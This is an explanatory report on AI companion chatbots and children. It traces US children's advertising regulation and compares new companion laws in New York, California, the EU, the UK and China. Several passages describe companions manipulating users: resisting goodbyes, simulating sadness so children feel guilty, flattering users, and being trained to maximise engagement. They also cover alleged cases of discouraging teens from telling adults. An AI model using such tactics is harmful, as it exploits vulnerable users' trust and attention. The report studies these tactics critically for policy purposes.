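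### What users gain

Companions also do some people good. In earlier research cited in the De Freitas paper on goodbyes, De Freitas and others found that talking to a companion can relieve loneliness, largely because people feel heard. In one of their studies, 314 people talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. The companion didn't need to keep people talking beyond the 15 minutes, so there is no obvious reason a companion would have to resist goodbyes to be comforting. But a week is too short to show whether the benefit lasts or whether people come to rely on the companion instead of looking for company elsewhere.

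Teenagers report benefits too. Some of those in the Reddit studies could tell a chatbot things they felt unable to tell anyone they knew. One, who had left school at 15 and seen many therapists, credited Character.AI with giving them a reason to go on. The 2026 study of Character.AI posts cites research in which younger teenagers often reported positive feelings after using Snapchat's chatbot. These accounts have the same weakness as the accounts of dependence, since people with strong feelings are more likely to write them. They suggest that abruptly removing a companion could hurt some of the teenagers the removal was meant to protect. In 22 of the 318 posts, teenagers were upset by changes to the app, including the deletion of favourite characters.

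### How companies have responded

Character.AI, which had allowed users as young as 13, began restricting open-ended chat for people under 18 in November 2025, after families sued the company. This goes much further than a warning because it removes the main activity that the teenagers in the Reddit study found hard to stop.

Toy makers and AI companies responded to the 2025 criticism mainly by emphasizing safety and privacy, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its AI toys after PIRG's first tests, and a year later its bear Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Alilo told NBC News in December 2025 that it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review", but its bunny failed again in 2026. In November 2026, more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop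 selling chatbot toys for children until independent tests showed they were safe. Amazon replied that it requires sellers to comply with the law, and eBay said it continually evaluates its policies.

Kumma's improvement shows that a manufacturer can fix a fault within a year once outsiders have demonstrated it, but researchers have seldom checked whether such fixes protect children in practice. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth*, reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI and found that remedies for most of the risks had only been proposed. Few had been built, and fewer still had been evaluated. The evaluations often measured technical performance instead of protection from harm. For instance, a filter for sexual content can pass every technical test and still let through a toy's plea for the child to stay, because the plea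 contains no sexual content.

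## Why were children's advertising rules built around developmental capacity?

In the 1970s, American regulators had to decide what to do about television commercials aimed at young children. A cereal commercial could be accurate and still seem wrong to show to a five-year-old. Anyone who wanted to restrict honest advertisements for legal products had to explain the harm, and the usual explanation was that a five-year-old doesn't know what an advertisement is for.

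### The argument from unfairness

The argument is that advertising is tolerable because adults expect advertisers to praise their products and leave out the drawbacks, and can allow for it. Wilcox and colleagues, the psychologists on the APA task force, describe a long-standing American policy based on this idea, which requires that the intended audience be able to identify commercial content as commercial, so that people can consider who is behind a claim when they judge it. Most children under about eight can't do this, for the developmental reasons covered earlier. An advertiser can therefore make one-sided claims to them without facing the scepticism that normally limits the effect of such claims.

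The task force therefore called advertising aimed at children under 7 or 8 "inherently unfair". It described advertising to children too young to recognize persuasive intent as "by its very nature exploitative".

An advertisement can mislead a young child without making a false claim. In *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children*, Westen recalls a psychologist's view that a very young child would hear a commercial with the cartoon character Tony the Tiger as "I'm your friend, and I want you to eat Sugar Frosted Flakes". Even if every fact about the cereal were correct, the child would still mistake the tiger for a friend, when he is there to sell cereal for the company.

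The argument assumes that advertising becomes fair once children understand it, because they can then protect themselves. But Livingstone and Helsper and several later teams found the evidence for this protection poor. That doesn't make it any fairer to advertise to five-year-olds, but it makes it harder to explain why protection should stop at eight. A possible reply is that fairness requires only a chance to discount the message, whether or not people take it. That seems reasonable for an adult, but less so for a nine-year-old who knows what commercials are for but forgets while watching one.

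Wilcox and colleagues also considered teaching children about advertising instead of restricting it. They put little weight on this because few studies had tested such lessons and they doubted that lessons could overcome young children's cognitive limits. They also thought that relying on lessons would make children responsible for defending themselves, which could amount to "blaming the victim". They recommended restricting television advertising in programmes made for, or mostly watched by, children aged 8 and under, and all advertising in schools for children of those ages.

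### Unfairness and deception in law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main American law on advertising, which bans "unfair or deceptive" practices. The legal meaning of "unfair" is narrower than the task force's. *Advertising to Kids and the FTC* (Beales, 2004) sets out the legal tests for unfairness and deception. Beales was then the FTC's director of consumer protection, and he opposed bans on advertising to children.

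An advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their choices. When an advertisement is aimed at children, the FTC considers how an ordinary child would understand it. The agency acted against a commercial in which toy helicopters seemed to hover, although unseen people were holding them up with wires. A child would expect the toy to fly, even if an adult might have suspected a trick.

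A practice can be unfair without misleading anyone. To prove unfairness, the FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC used its unfairness power against a rice commercial in which a young child cooked at a stove without an adult, and against commercials that invited children to telephone characters such as Santa Claus and the Easter Bunny. The calls typically cost $2 for the first minute and 45 cents for each additional minute. The charges went on the parents' telephone bill, and the parents had no way to decline them.

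The task force's argument fits this test awkwardly. It gives a good reason to think that young children can't avoid being persuaded, but the FTC would also have to show a substantial injury, and wanting a particular cereal may not be one. The argument fitted an older definition of unfairness better. MacLeod, Brunins and Kertesz, in *Three Rules and a Constitution*, trace that definition to a 1964 rule on cigarettes, which asked, among other things, whether a practice was "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous". The Supreme Court accepted it in 1972. The FTC dropped the moral criterion in 1980, partly because it was under attack for trying to restrict children's advertising, and Congress wrote the present test into law in 1994.

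Westen prefers to treat advertising to very young children as deception. In his view, children who don't know they are being advertised to are deceived about that, whatever they learn about the product. He compares this with older cases in which the FTC stopped actors in white coats from passing as doctors, and with the agency's concern about subliminal advertising, which supposedly bypassed people's defences unnoticed.

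### The FCC's compromise of 1974

In the early 1970s, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, considered banning advertising to young children but adopted milder measures. A major reason seems to have been the lack of clear research on how television advertising affected children's development, according to EBSCO's *FTC Conducts Hearings on Ads Aimed at Children*.

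In 1974, the FCC issued a policy that accepted children as a special audience. According to a later FCC notice, *Children's Television Obligations Of Digital Television Broadcasters* (2000), the commission concluded that children trust commercials more than adults do and "cannot distinguish conceptually between programming and advertising". It told broadcasters that it expected them to take several steps in response.

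First, it expected them to follow their industry's voluntary limits on advertising in children's programmes, which were 12 minutes an hour on weekdays and 9.5 minutes at weekends. Such limits reduce the number of commercials children see, but don't help children recognize them as advertising.

Broadcasters also had to separate programmes from commercials. They used "bumpers", which the FCC later required to last at least five seconds, with a message such as "and now a word from our sponsor". Bumpers are supposed to help children notice the change, but Wilcox and colleagues report that children under 4 or 5 often miss it anyway, and an older child who notices it may still not know what commercials are for.

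Finally, the FCC wanted to end host-selling, in which a programme's characters or presenters sell products during or next to that programme. If a puppet hosts a show and then recommends a cereal in the break, a child is less likely to notice that the show has stopped, and the recommendation comes from someone the child already likes. The FCC's restriction addressed the child's confusion more thoroughly than the child's affection for the puppet, because it applied only around the character's own programme. The same puppet could recommend the same cereal next to a different show, and a child who loved the puppet might be just as persuaded.

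In 1984 the FCC repealed its guidelines on the amount of advertising, and advertising in children's programmes increased. Congress responded with the Children's Television Act of 1990, which limits advertising in children's programmes to 10.5 minutes an hour at weekends and 12 minutes on weekdays. The FCC applies these limits to programmes made for children aged 12 and under. The weekend limit is a minute higher than the voluntary limit of 1974, but it is legally binding. Stations must certify compliance when they renew their licences, and the FCC has fined some that exceeded the limits.

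Congress also reaffirmed the policies on separation and host-selling when it passed the Act. Another FCC policy covers "program-length commercials". If a station shows a half-hour cartoon based on a line of toys and runs one 30-second commercial for those toys during it, the FCC counts all 30 minutes as advertising, which is far more than the Act allows in an hour. If the station runs the commercial at another time of day, the cartoon doesn't count as advertising, although it may do more than the commercial to make children want the toys.

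The FCC adopted host-selling restrictions for programmes' websites in 2004, then narrowed them and exempted some third-party sites, as its *Broadcast Services; Children's Television; Cable Operators* (2006) explains. The change followed a joint proposal from broadcasters, cable companies and children's advocates.

### The FTC's attempt at a ban

In 1978, after petitions from three advocacy groups, the FTC went further than the FCC had and proposed a rule with three main parts. The first would have banned all television advertising to audiences with a significant share of children too young to understand the purpose of advertising, initially taken to mean children under eight. The second would have banned advertising for the sugary foods most likely to cause tooth decay to audiences with many children aged 8 to 11. The third would have required companies advertising other sugary foods to those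 older children to pay for balancing messages about health or nutrition.

The rule would have protected younger children because they could not recognize persuasion, but the proposals for older children relied on a different idea of capacity. Westen, who ran the proceeding, explains that the FTC staff thought children of 8 to 11 knew when someone was advertising to them but could not weigh the pleasure of eating sweets now against tooth decay later.

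The FTC received more than 60,000 pages of written comments, and its hearings produced another 6,000 pages of transcript. In their final 1981 report, the staff concluded that children aged six and under trust television advertising indiscriminately and do not understand its bias. They nevertheless recommended abandoning the rule because they could not find a workable remedy. Disclosures would not help children that young, for the same reason that the children did not understand the commercials. The remaining option was a ban, but the staff could not find a way to limit it to advertising that reached mainly young children.

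According to Beales, the ban would have affected only one network programme, *Captain Kangaroo*, if it had applied where children aged 2 to 6 made up at least half of the audience, or even 30%. Lowering the threshold to 20% would have brought in 24 programmes, but up to 80% of the people affected would then have been older than the children the rule was for. Most of those programmes aired on weekend mornings, when young children did only 13% of their viewing, so even a complete ban on weekend-morning commercials would have left most of their viewing unaffected.

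Other definitions worked no better. Westen says that the most popular programme among young children was *I Love Lucy*, a comedy for general audiences, so a ban limited to children's programmes would not have covered advertisements shown during it. The staff also struggled to define an advertisement "aimed at" young children. Sugar was a separate problem because dental researchers disagreed on how to measure a food's tendency to cause tooth decay. A ban based on decay might have stopped advertisements for raisins but allowed them for fizzy drinks.

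These are serious objections to a rule for broadcast television, where everyone watching a channel sees the same commercial. They do not show that advertising to young children is fair, and the staff did not say it was.

The proposal also faced strong political opposition. According to Westen, its opponents raised $16 million, a quarter of the FTC's budget. They included the cereal, sugar, toy and broadcasting industries, and cigarette companies that feared they would be next. The Washington Post, usually friendly to the FTC, said the proposal would turn the agency into a "great national nanny". In 1980 Congress let the FTC's funding lapse, which briefly shut the agency down. It also passed a law forbidding the FTC to base any rule in the proceeding, or in a similar one, on unfairness.

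The public may have been less hostile than Congress. *A funny thing happened on the way to advertising deregulation* (Pertschuk, 1982) cites a 1979 poll for the television network ABC in which 72% of respondents supported a ban on all advertising to children under eight. Pertschuk chaired the FTC during most of the proceeding, so he had an interest in citing the poll.

Explanations of why the ban failed depend partly on who is giving them. Westen thinks the reasons were mainly political, though he admits that the staff never solved the problem of mixed audiences. MacLeod and colleagues, a former FTC official and two other lawyers at his firm, emphasize the staff's finding that a ban would suppress too much useful advertising for too little benefit. They accept that political pressure made the FTC look harder at the evidence. Beales thinks Congress was responding to real overreach. The audience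 problem is the best-supported explanation, because supporters and opponents of the rule describe it in much the same way. But it doesn't explain why Congress stopped the FTC from using unfairness as a basis for the rule before the staff had finished their work.

The 1980 law left deception as the only basis for a similar rule. Before the proceeding ended, Mnookin and Foote (1980) pointed out in *The "kid vid" crusade* that the FTC had relied mainly on unfairness, which had few precedents, rather than the well-established standard of deception. In *Unhealthy food advertising to children* (2022), the Network for Public Health Law urged the FTC to use the deception standard to regulate food advertising during children's programmes.

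### Free speech and the mixed audience

The Supreme Court extended First Amendment protection to advertising in 1976, two years before the FTC's proposal. In 1980 the Court set out a test that courts still use. The government may ban misleading advertising. To restrict truthful advertising for a legal product, it must have a substantial interest, show that the restriction directly advances that interest, and restrict no more speech than necessary.

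Westen answers that the First Amendment doesn't protect deceptive speech. If a commercial deceives every five-year-old who sees it, the government can ban it without passing the rest of the test. This is a good argument if only five-year-olds are watching, but a parent in the same room isn't deceived by the commercial and has a right to see it.

Beales thinks this would defeat a ban. He cites a 2001 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts rule against outdoor tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of a school or playground. The Court agreed that preventing children from smoking was a compelling aim and that the rule would help, but it found that the rule kept too much truthful information from adults. The mixed audience was therefore a constitutional problem as well as a practical one, and a ban would have a better chance in court if the advertising reached only young children.

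### The bans in Quebec and Sweden

Quebec bans commercial advertising directed at children under 13. A toy company challenged the ban, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld it by three votes to two in *Irwin Toy Ltd. v. Québec (Procureur général)* (1989). All five judges who decided the case agreed that the ban limited freedom of expression. The majority accepted the goal of "protecting children against manipulation through such advertising" and found a ban a reasonable way to achieve it. The company's side had argued for milder measures, but the majority replied that it would not require legislatures "to choose the least ambitious means to protect vulnerable groups".

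In 1989, Canadian judges upheld Quebec's ban on advertising to children. Their judgment cites the FTC's 1981 staff report, which American officials had used to explain why they were giving up on a ban of their own. The courts' approaches to free speech explain much of the difference. American courts ask whether a restriction goes further than necessary, while the Canadian majority gave the legislature more room to decide how much protection children needed. Quebec's ban also depended on whether an advertisement was directed at children, the kind of definition that had troubled the FTC staff, but the Canadian court rejected an argument that the law was too vague.

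Sweden banned television advertising to children under 12. The Advertising Association says that Bjurström's research, which found that children develop a fuller understanding of advertising at around 12 or later, was instrumental in the decision.

Both places chose a much higher age than the American proposals:

| Rule or proposal | Children covered |
|---|---|
| Ban considered in the FTC staff's final report, 1981 | 6 and under |
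| FTC's proposed ban on all television advertising, 1978 | Under 8 |
| APA task force's proposed restrictions, 2004 | 8 and under |
| Sweden's television ban | Under 12 |
| Time limits under the Children's Television Act, 1990 | 12 and under |
| Quebec's ban | Under 13 |

Governments can't choose between these ages using developmental research alone. A government that wants children to know that commercials sell things will pick a lower age than one that wants them to understand persuasion fully, and a cautious government will add a year or two.

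The judges in the Canadian case asked whether the legislature had reached a reasonable conclusion, so their ruling doesn't establish that Quebec's ban improved children's lives. To measure whether the ban changed what children eat or ask for, researchers would need to compare similar children inside and outside it and account for advertising that crosses the border. How much that evidence matters depends on the purpose of the ban. A ban meant to reduce obesity or tooth decay has failed if children's diets stay the same, but if advertising to young children is unfair in itself, a ban does some good whenever it stops an advertisement from reaching them.

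### Industry codes and the FTC's 2023 recommendations

American advertisers have their own code for advertising to children under 12, run by the Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU). Under its guidelines, advertisers should not exploit children's credulity or suggest to children that their peers will accept them more if they own a product.

Two assessments from 2004 disagree about how well the voluntary code worked. Beales describes an active programme that handled more than 100 cases and inquiries a year, and points out that a voluntary code doesn't have to satisfy the First Amendment. Wilcox and colleagues admired the principles but found the code vague and the enforcement weak, with a small staff that reviewed advertisements only after complaints. That staff could be busy with a hundred cases a year and still leave most advertisements unexamined. A complaint-based system also works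 poorly for young children, who are unlikely to complain about advertising they don't recognize.

Industry codes seem to work better when a regulator monitors compliance. In 1999 the FTC reported that only half of alcohol companies were following their industry's rule against advertising where at least half of the audience was under 21. When it checked again in 2003, compliance had reached 99%, and the industry later lowered the threshold to 30%. Near-perfect compliance with the original rule was a modest achievement, however, because the rule was very permissive. In children's television, by contrast, the amount of advertising rose after the FCC withdrew its guidelines in 1984.

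In 2023 FTC staff returned to the subject because of online advertising that blends into games, videos and social media. The FTC makes five recommendations. Companies should keep advertising clearly separate from children's entertainment and educational content. When a product appears, they should explain aloud and on screen that the message is commercial. Advertisers, platforms and others should agree on a simple icon for sponsored content and help educate children, parents and teachers. Platforms should consider requiring creators to declare advertising and giving parents controls to limit or block it.

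The first recommendation revives the separation policy of 1974. Explanations, icons and lessons are likely to help a ten-year-old much more than a five-year-old, because they depend on a child understanding what adults say about advertising. FTC staff had concluded in 1981 that information would not work for children aged six and under. The recommendations are voluntary, although the FTC says it may take action against blurred advertising that is unfair or deceptive.

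### Objections to protecting children by age

Children of the same age differ a great deal in how well they understand advertising. In the research by Oates, Blades and Gunter described earlier, some 8-year-olds already talked about advertising as persuasion, while most 10-year-olds did not. Any age limit will therefore protect some children who don't need protection and miss others who do.

Westen notes that the law already uses age limits for work, marriage and voting, and lets minors back out of contracts, although people mature at different rates. Broadcasters also can't test each viewer. Any age limit will be wrong for some children, but a precocious seven-year-old who misses a cereal commercial loses very little, while a limit set at eight leaves a ten-year-old who doesn't understand the commercial unprotected. Variation between children is therefore a better argument for a higher age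 limit than for having none, though a higher limit also restricts more advertising to people who understand it.

Critics also argue that protecting children from commercials is a job for parents, who buy the cereal and can turn off the television. Beales says the FTC has succeeded mainly when it dealt with things parents couldn't control, such as telephone charges they learned about too late. By the time he was writing, parents could also easily find something without commercials, since more than 90% of American households had a video recorder in 2003, compared with about 1% in 1980.

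Westen asks why companies spend $15 billion a year advertising to children if parents make the decisions. That spending suggests that children influence what their parents buy, though not that parents can't refuse. Wilcox and colleagues add that studies have found arguments are common when parents say no to something a child has seen advertised. Westen's more basic objection is that deceiving a child is wrong even if a parent can limit the damage.

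Beales's argument is also weaker now than it was in 2004. It was reasonable then to expect a parent to choose a video, but FTC staff wrote in 2023 that parents could not keep up with changing technology even if they could somehow monitor most of their children's time online. By Beales's own standard, regulators have a stronger case when parents can't see or control what a company is doing.

The last objection is that advertising paid for children's programmes, and a ban based on the share of young children in the audience would have taken the most revenue from the programmes best at attracting them. Westen suggests other ways to pay for the programmes. The FCC could have required stations to carry them without advertising in return for free use of the public airwaves, or Congress could have offered tax credits or given more money to public television. These were realistic options, but the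 FTC could not order any of them, so a ban on its own might have left children with fewer programmes.

In 1984, the FCC lifted its advertising guidelines and left the supply of educational programmes to the market. Stations could now sell more advertising around children's programmes, but commercial television showed markedly fewer educational ones. Congress concluded that broadcasters had little commercial reason to make them, and the Children's Television Act of 1990 required the FCC to consider, when renewing a station's licence, whether the station had served children's educational needs.

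## What do current laws require of companions used by minors and other vulnerable people?

In 1981, the FTC staff gave up on banning television advertising to young children, largely because adults watched the same programmes. A chatbot usually talks to one person at a time, so a company that knows each user's age can follow one set of rules for children and another for adults. By July 2026, 12 American states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. California and New York adopted the most comprehensive of these laws in September and October.

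### New York's twelve unsafe features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's bill *S. 9051--B* (2026) on 28 October 2026. It applies to any generative AI system that people can write or talk to and that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses". A company doesn't have to sell the product as a companion, so the definition seems to include ChatGPT as well as Character.AI and Miko 3. Chatbots offered only for customer service, research or technical help are exempt only if they can't respond on other subjects, so a homework helper that also chats about a user's bad day probably isn't exempt.

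The law lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that companies may not provide to users under 18:

| Subject | What a companion may not do |
|---|---|
| What it is | (a) Suggest that it is human or alive, or has human emotions; (g) deceive minors about being a machine without feelings |
| Relationships | (b) Imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them; (h) simulate companionship in other ways that the attorney general identifies by regulation |
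| Emotional influence | (c) Offer personal opinions or make emotional appeals; (d) flatter the user; (e) bring up the user's emotions unprompted |
| Memory | (f) Use health information or personal matters learned in an earlier session or more than 12 hours before |
| Harmful content | (i) Promote suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse; (l) produce sexual content |
| Isolation | (j) Encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from suitable adults |
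| Engagement | (k) Optimize engagement in a way that supersedes safety guardrails |

Miko 3's reply about feeling sad would probably break clauses (a) and (c). The tester's leading question makes no difference, because clause (c) covers "prompted or unprompted" appeals. The bill's sponsor seems to have had such replies in mind. According to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026), her memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users set them aside, so that the users feel guilty and keep talking.

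Clause (g) deals most directly with children who don't recognize persuasion. It treats outputs as deceptive if they tend to deceive minors, "including, but not limited to, credulous and unthinking minors". New York's wording therefore protects a child who is easier to fool than most, whereas the FTC considers how an ordinary child would understand an advertisement. But the clause covers only deception about whether the companion is a machine, not about what the company has to gain.

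To avoid the ban, a company must use an approved method to check that a user is an adult. The features are unlawful for any user whose age it hasn't checked this way. It may accept a user's word only if the user claims to be a minor. It must offer more than one method, including one that either doesn't require government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must delete the information used for the check immediately afterwards, unless another law requires it to be kept.

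The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages, repayment of profits and a court order to stop. The law doesn't define whether a violation means one message, one child or one feature, so the total could vary enormously. Courts can also order a company to destroy data it obtained unlawfully and any algorithm trained on that data. Users can't sue under the law. An earlier version would have let them, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026).

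The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the bill's text, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) and *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026). Bot Mutiny found one news report that gave 1 June instead, and notes that the approval memo the governor issued when she signed the bill may change the date. New York governors often use such memos to record amendments that the legislature has agreed to pass later, so some details of the law could still change.

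### What the engagement clause leaves permitted

Clause (k), the only one that mentions engagement, bans "outputs that optimize user engagement that supersede the covered AI companion's safety guardrails". The grammar is awkward, but it seems to mean that a companion may not override its own safety measures to keep someone talking. For example, a chatbot that normally ends conversations about dangerous stunts would break this rule if it continued one to keep a child from leaving.

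The clause covers what a companion writes but not the reward used to train it, so a company may still train on conversation length or return visits. The clause also sets no minimum for the guardrails. If a company's guardrails cover only sexual content and self-harm, its companion can plead with a child to stay without superseding any of them. The attorney general would then have to rely on the other clauses.

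Those clauses would cover many pleas, but not every tactic. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, hinting that users would miss something kept them talking longest. A hint such as "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" might count as suggesting that the chatbot has human wishes. But "There's one more surprising fact about sharks" would have much the same effect without claiming a feeling, a relationship or an opinion.

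In the invented example of Chai's method, the highest-scoring reply to a user going to bed was a character's confession of a secret. New York's law would probably prohibit sending that reply to a child, because it suggests that the character is human. The app could then send the second-highest-scoring reply, a question about the user's plans for tomorrow. Both replies scored well because they would probably keep her talking.

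Clause (k) may be hard to enforce even where it applies, because people can rarely tell from a reply alone whether a company optimized it for engagement. Unlike outside researchers, the attorney general could demand internal records in a lawsuit, but would still have to connect them to particular replies.

### California's two laws

California's first companion law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. When companies knew a user was a minor, it required them to disclose that the user was talking to AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit content. Three hours is a long time for a child, who can also keep talking after the reminder.

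Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much more detailed law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose family has sued OpenAI. The law replaces SB 243's provisions for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Those provisions end on 1 January 2027, but most of the new duties don't begin until 1 July. This appears to leave a six-month gap in which neither set of protections for minors applies, although companies must still have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

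The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires companies to either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections for children. By default, a child can use a company's companions for at most one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change those limits. That allows 14 hours a week, compared with the 89 hours of screen time that one teenager on the Character.AI forum reported. The default settings also turn off push notifications and prevent the chatbot from using earlier conversations in new ones, with some exceptions for 16- and 17-year-olds.

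The law also requires "reasonable measures" to prevent a companion from discouraging breaks, suggesting that a child needs to return often, or claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion. The same requirement covers expressing romantic interest, claiming a special understanding of the child, encouraging the child to rely on the companion for emotional support, praising the child excessively, and asking for gifts or purchases as a condition of continuing the relationship.

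The rule about breaks fits the goodbye tactics better than anything in New York's law because it covers a companion's intended effect as well as its words. The fact about sharks might violate that rule. But California's standard is more lenient, since a company that took reasonable precautions may not be liable for an isolated reply.

California also requires companies to label advertisements shown to children in these conversations and bars them from using personal information from a child's chats to target those advertisements. Companies may still advertise products related to an interest the child has expressed in the same session. For example, if a child tells a companion that she wants a toy horse, the app could show her a labelled advertisement for one.

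Before releasing a new or substantially changed companion, a company must assess its risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The assessment covers foreseeable physical and financial harm, privacy violations, discrimination, and severe psychological harm "to a reasonable child". That last phrase could be a problem because a companion that badly harmed a few children who were unusually easy to manipulate might still pass if an average child would have been unharmed.

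Independent auditors must check compliance every two years, but the first audits aren't due until 2029 at the earliest. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million, probably including many companion start-ups, are exempt until 2032. Public prosecutors can seek $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Unlike in New York, children who suffer actual harm can sue for many violations, though emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

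Neither state's law forbids companies from rewarding their chatbots for engagement, but California's comes closer by limiting how they use data. A company may use a child's personal information from chats only for a few purposes, such as providing or maintaining a service the child requested. Training a reward model on those chats to lengthen later conversations seems hard to justify as one of these purposes, though a company might argue that training is part of maintaining the service. An earlier California bill, AB 1064, explicitly restricted training on children's information. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* analysis records that the Senate removed the restriction in September 2025, and Newsom later vetoed the bill.

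California went further with toys. Newsom signed a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16, according to the nonprofit news organization CalMatters. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* reports that New York's lawmakers passed a five-year moratorium while a task force studies how such toys affect children's development. Under a moratorium, regulators don't have to decide which of a toy's sentences are manipulative.

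### The states' suit against OpenAI and action in Washington

States can also use consumer protection laws that long predate chatbots. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under such laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. *As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action* (Gioino, 2026) describes two of the complaints. Iowa alleged that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. Arizona alleged that it pushes teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities.

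OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. The states have yet to prove their allegations, and most of those Gioino describes are about harmful advice, not training for engagement. But the suit may show how broadly general rules against unfair and deceptive practices apply, and those rules protect adults too.

In September 2025, the FTC began an inquiry into companion chatbots and ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Snap and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The FTC uses this kind of inquiry to gather information without accusing a company of breaking the law. It can obtain internal records that could show what a company rewarded its chatbot for.

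In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors and require age checks for all users. A year later, Levy said Congress was still doing little to regulate AI.

### Rules in Europe and China

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the exploitation materially distorts the person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion can be either the system's "objective" or its "effect", so the ban can cover a manipulative tactic that a companion learned in training and that nobody at the company intended.

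The ban covers only significant harm. Persuading a child to play for ten more minutes would not qualify, although causing months of lost sleep might. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give the example of an AI toy that keeps children interested by rewarding them for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture. The danger there is obvious, but it would be harder to decide whether the ban covers a toy that only makes a child feel guilty every bedtime.

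The EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling. This would limit some of the personalized selling that Kopp warns about. But the rule applies to services that spread users' content to the public, so it may not cover a private conversation with a toy. It also doesn't cover a companion's plea for the user to stay, since that isn't an advertisement.

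Under Britain's children's code, which the country's data protection regulator has applied since 2021, online services should not nudge children into giving up unnecessary personal data or turning off privacy protections. They also should not use children's personal data to keep them engaged, and should offer a neutral choice about whether to continue, without suggesting that children will miss out if they stop. Such suggestions closely resemble the tactic that worked best on De Freitas and colleagues' participants. However, the code depends on data protection law, so it may not cover a standard plea to stay that uses none of the child's personal data.

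In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for comment on human-like AI services that address the purpose of companions more directly. Under the draft, companies could not design a service with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users psychologically or inducing dependence. They would have to let users leave easily, show them a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor. A company could still reward long conversations in training and say that its goal was enjoyment, so the rule's effect would depend on how officials judged a design goal.

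### Protection for adults

The rules differ in whether they cover adults and in what part of a companion they regulate:

| Rule | What it mainly regulates | Training for engagement | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 companion law | Disclosure and crisis response | Permitted | Covered |
| California's SB 243, as amended | Disclosure and crisis response | Permitted | Covered |
| New York's S9051B | Relational features and content | Permitted | Covered only until an age check |
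| California's SB 1119 | Relational features, content, time and advertising | Permitted, with limits on children's data | Covered only if a company protects everyone |
| EU AI Act's ban on exploitation | Harmful distortion of behaviour | Banned if it produces that harm | Covered if vulnerable |
| UK children's code | Use of children's data | Limited where it uses that data | Not covered |
| China's 2025 draft | Disclosure, relationships and design goals | Restricted if dependence is a goal | Covered |

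New York's 2025 law requires companions to remind users every three hours that they are not human, and to refer users in crisis to help. It covers users of any age, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. A reminder could help someone temporarily absorbed in a conversation, but it would help a person with dementia less if they forget it or the chatbot contradicts it a minute later.

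California requires a notice only if a "reasonable person" would mistake the chatbot for a human. A company could argue that a reasonable person would not be misled, even if it knew that some of its users would be.

The stronger American protections mostly end at 18. Thongbue Wongbandue, the retired chef who set out to meet "Big sis Billie", was 76. S9051B would have required Meta to check his age before offering him a chatbot that claimed to be real, but would have allowed it once he had shown that he was an adult. The EU's ban fits a case like his better because it covers disability and old age, and his death would clearly count as significant harm. Lawyers would still have to show that the chatbot exploited his impairment and that this was reasonably likely to cause such harm.

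### Legal objections

The most immediate objection to New York's law is that it is vague. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, told Levy that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The law doesn't define flattery, so a company can't be sure whether its chatbot may call a child's poem wonderful. A maths tutoring chatbot that presents itself as the child's teacher might be claiming a professional relationship. The attorney general could settle some of these questions through regulations, but companies may have to comply with the law before the regulations are issued.

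Business groups also object to the law's breadth. The Business Council of New York State argued in May 2026 that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports. This claim seems exaggerated, since a company can keep serving minors if it removes the listed features. But removing them reliably from a general chatbot is difficult, and some companies may find it cheaper to exclude children. OpenAI, by contrast, supported California's law, saying it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools", according to CalMatters.

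Free speech could be a more serious obstacle. American courts usually apply a stricter test to rules that restrict speech because of its content than to rules on advertising. In 2011 the Supreme Court used that test to strike down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. A ban on companions offering opinions or flattery looks like a rule about content. States can answer that they are regulating how a product behaves, and that a machine misleads a child when it claims to have feelings. That defense is stronger for rules against false claims of emotion than for rules against praise or opinions.

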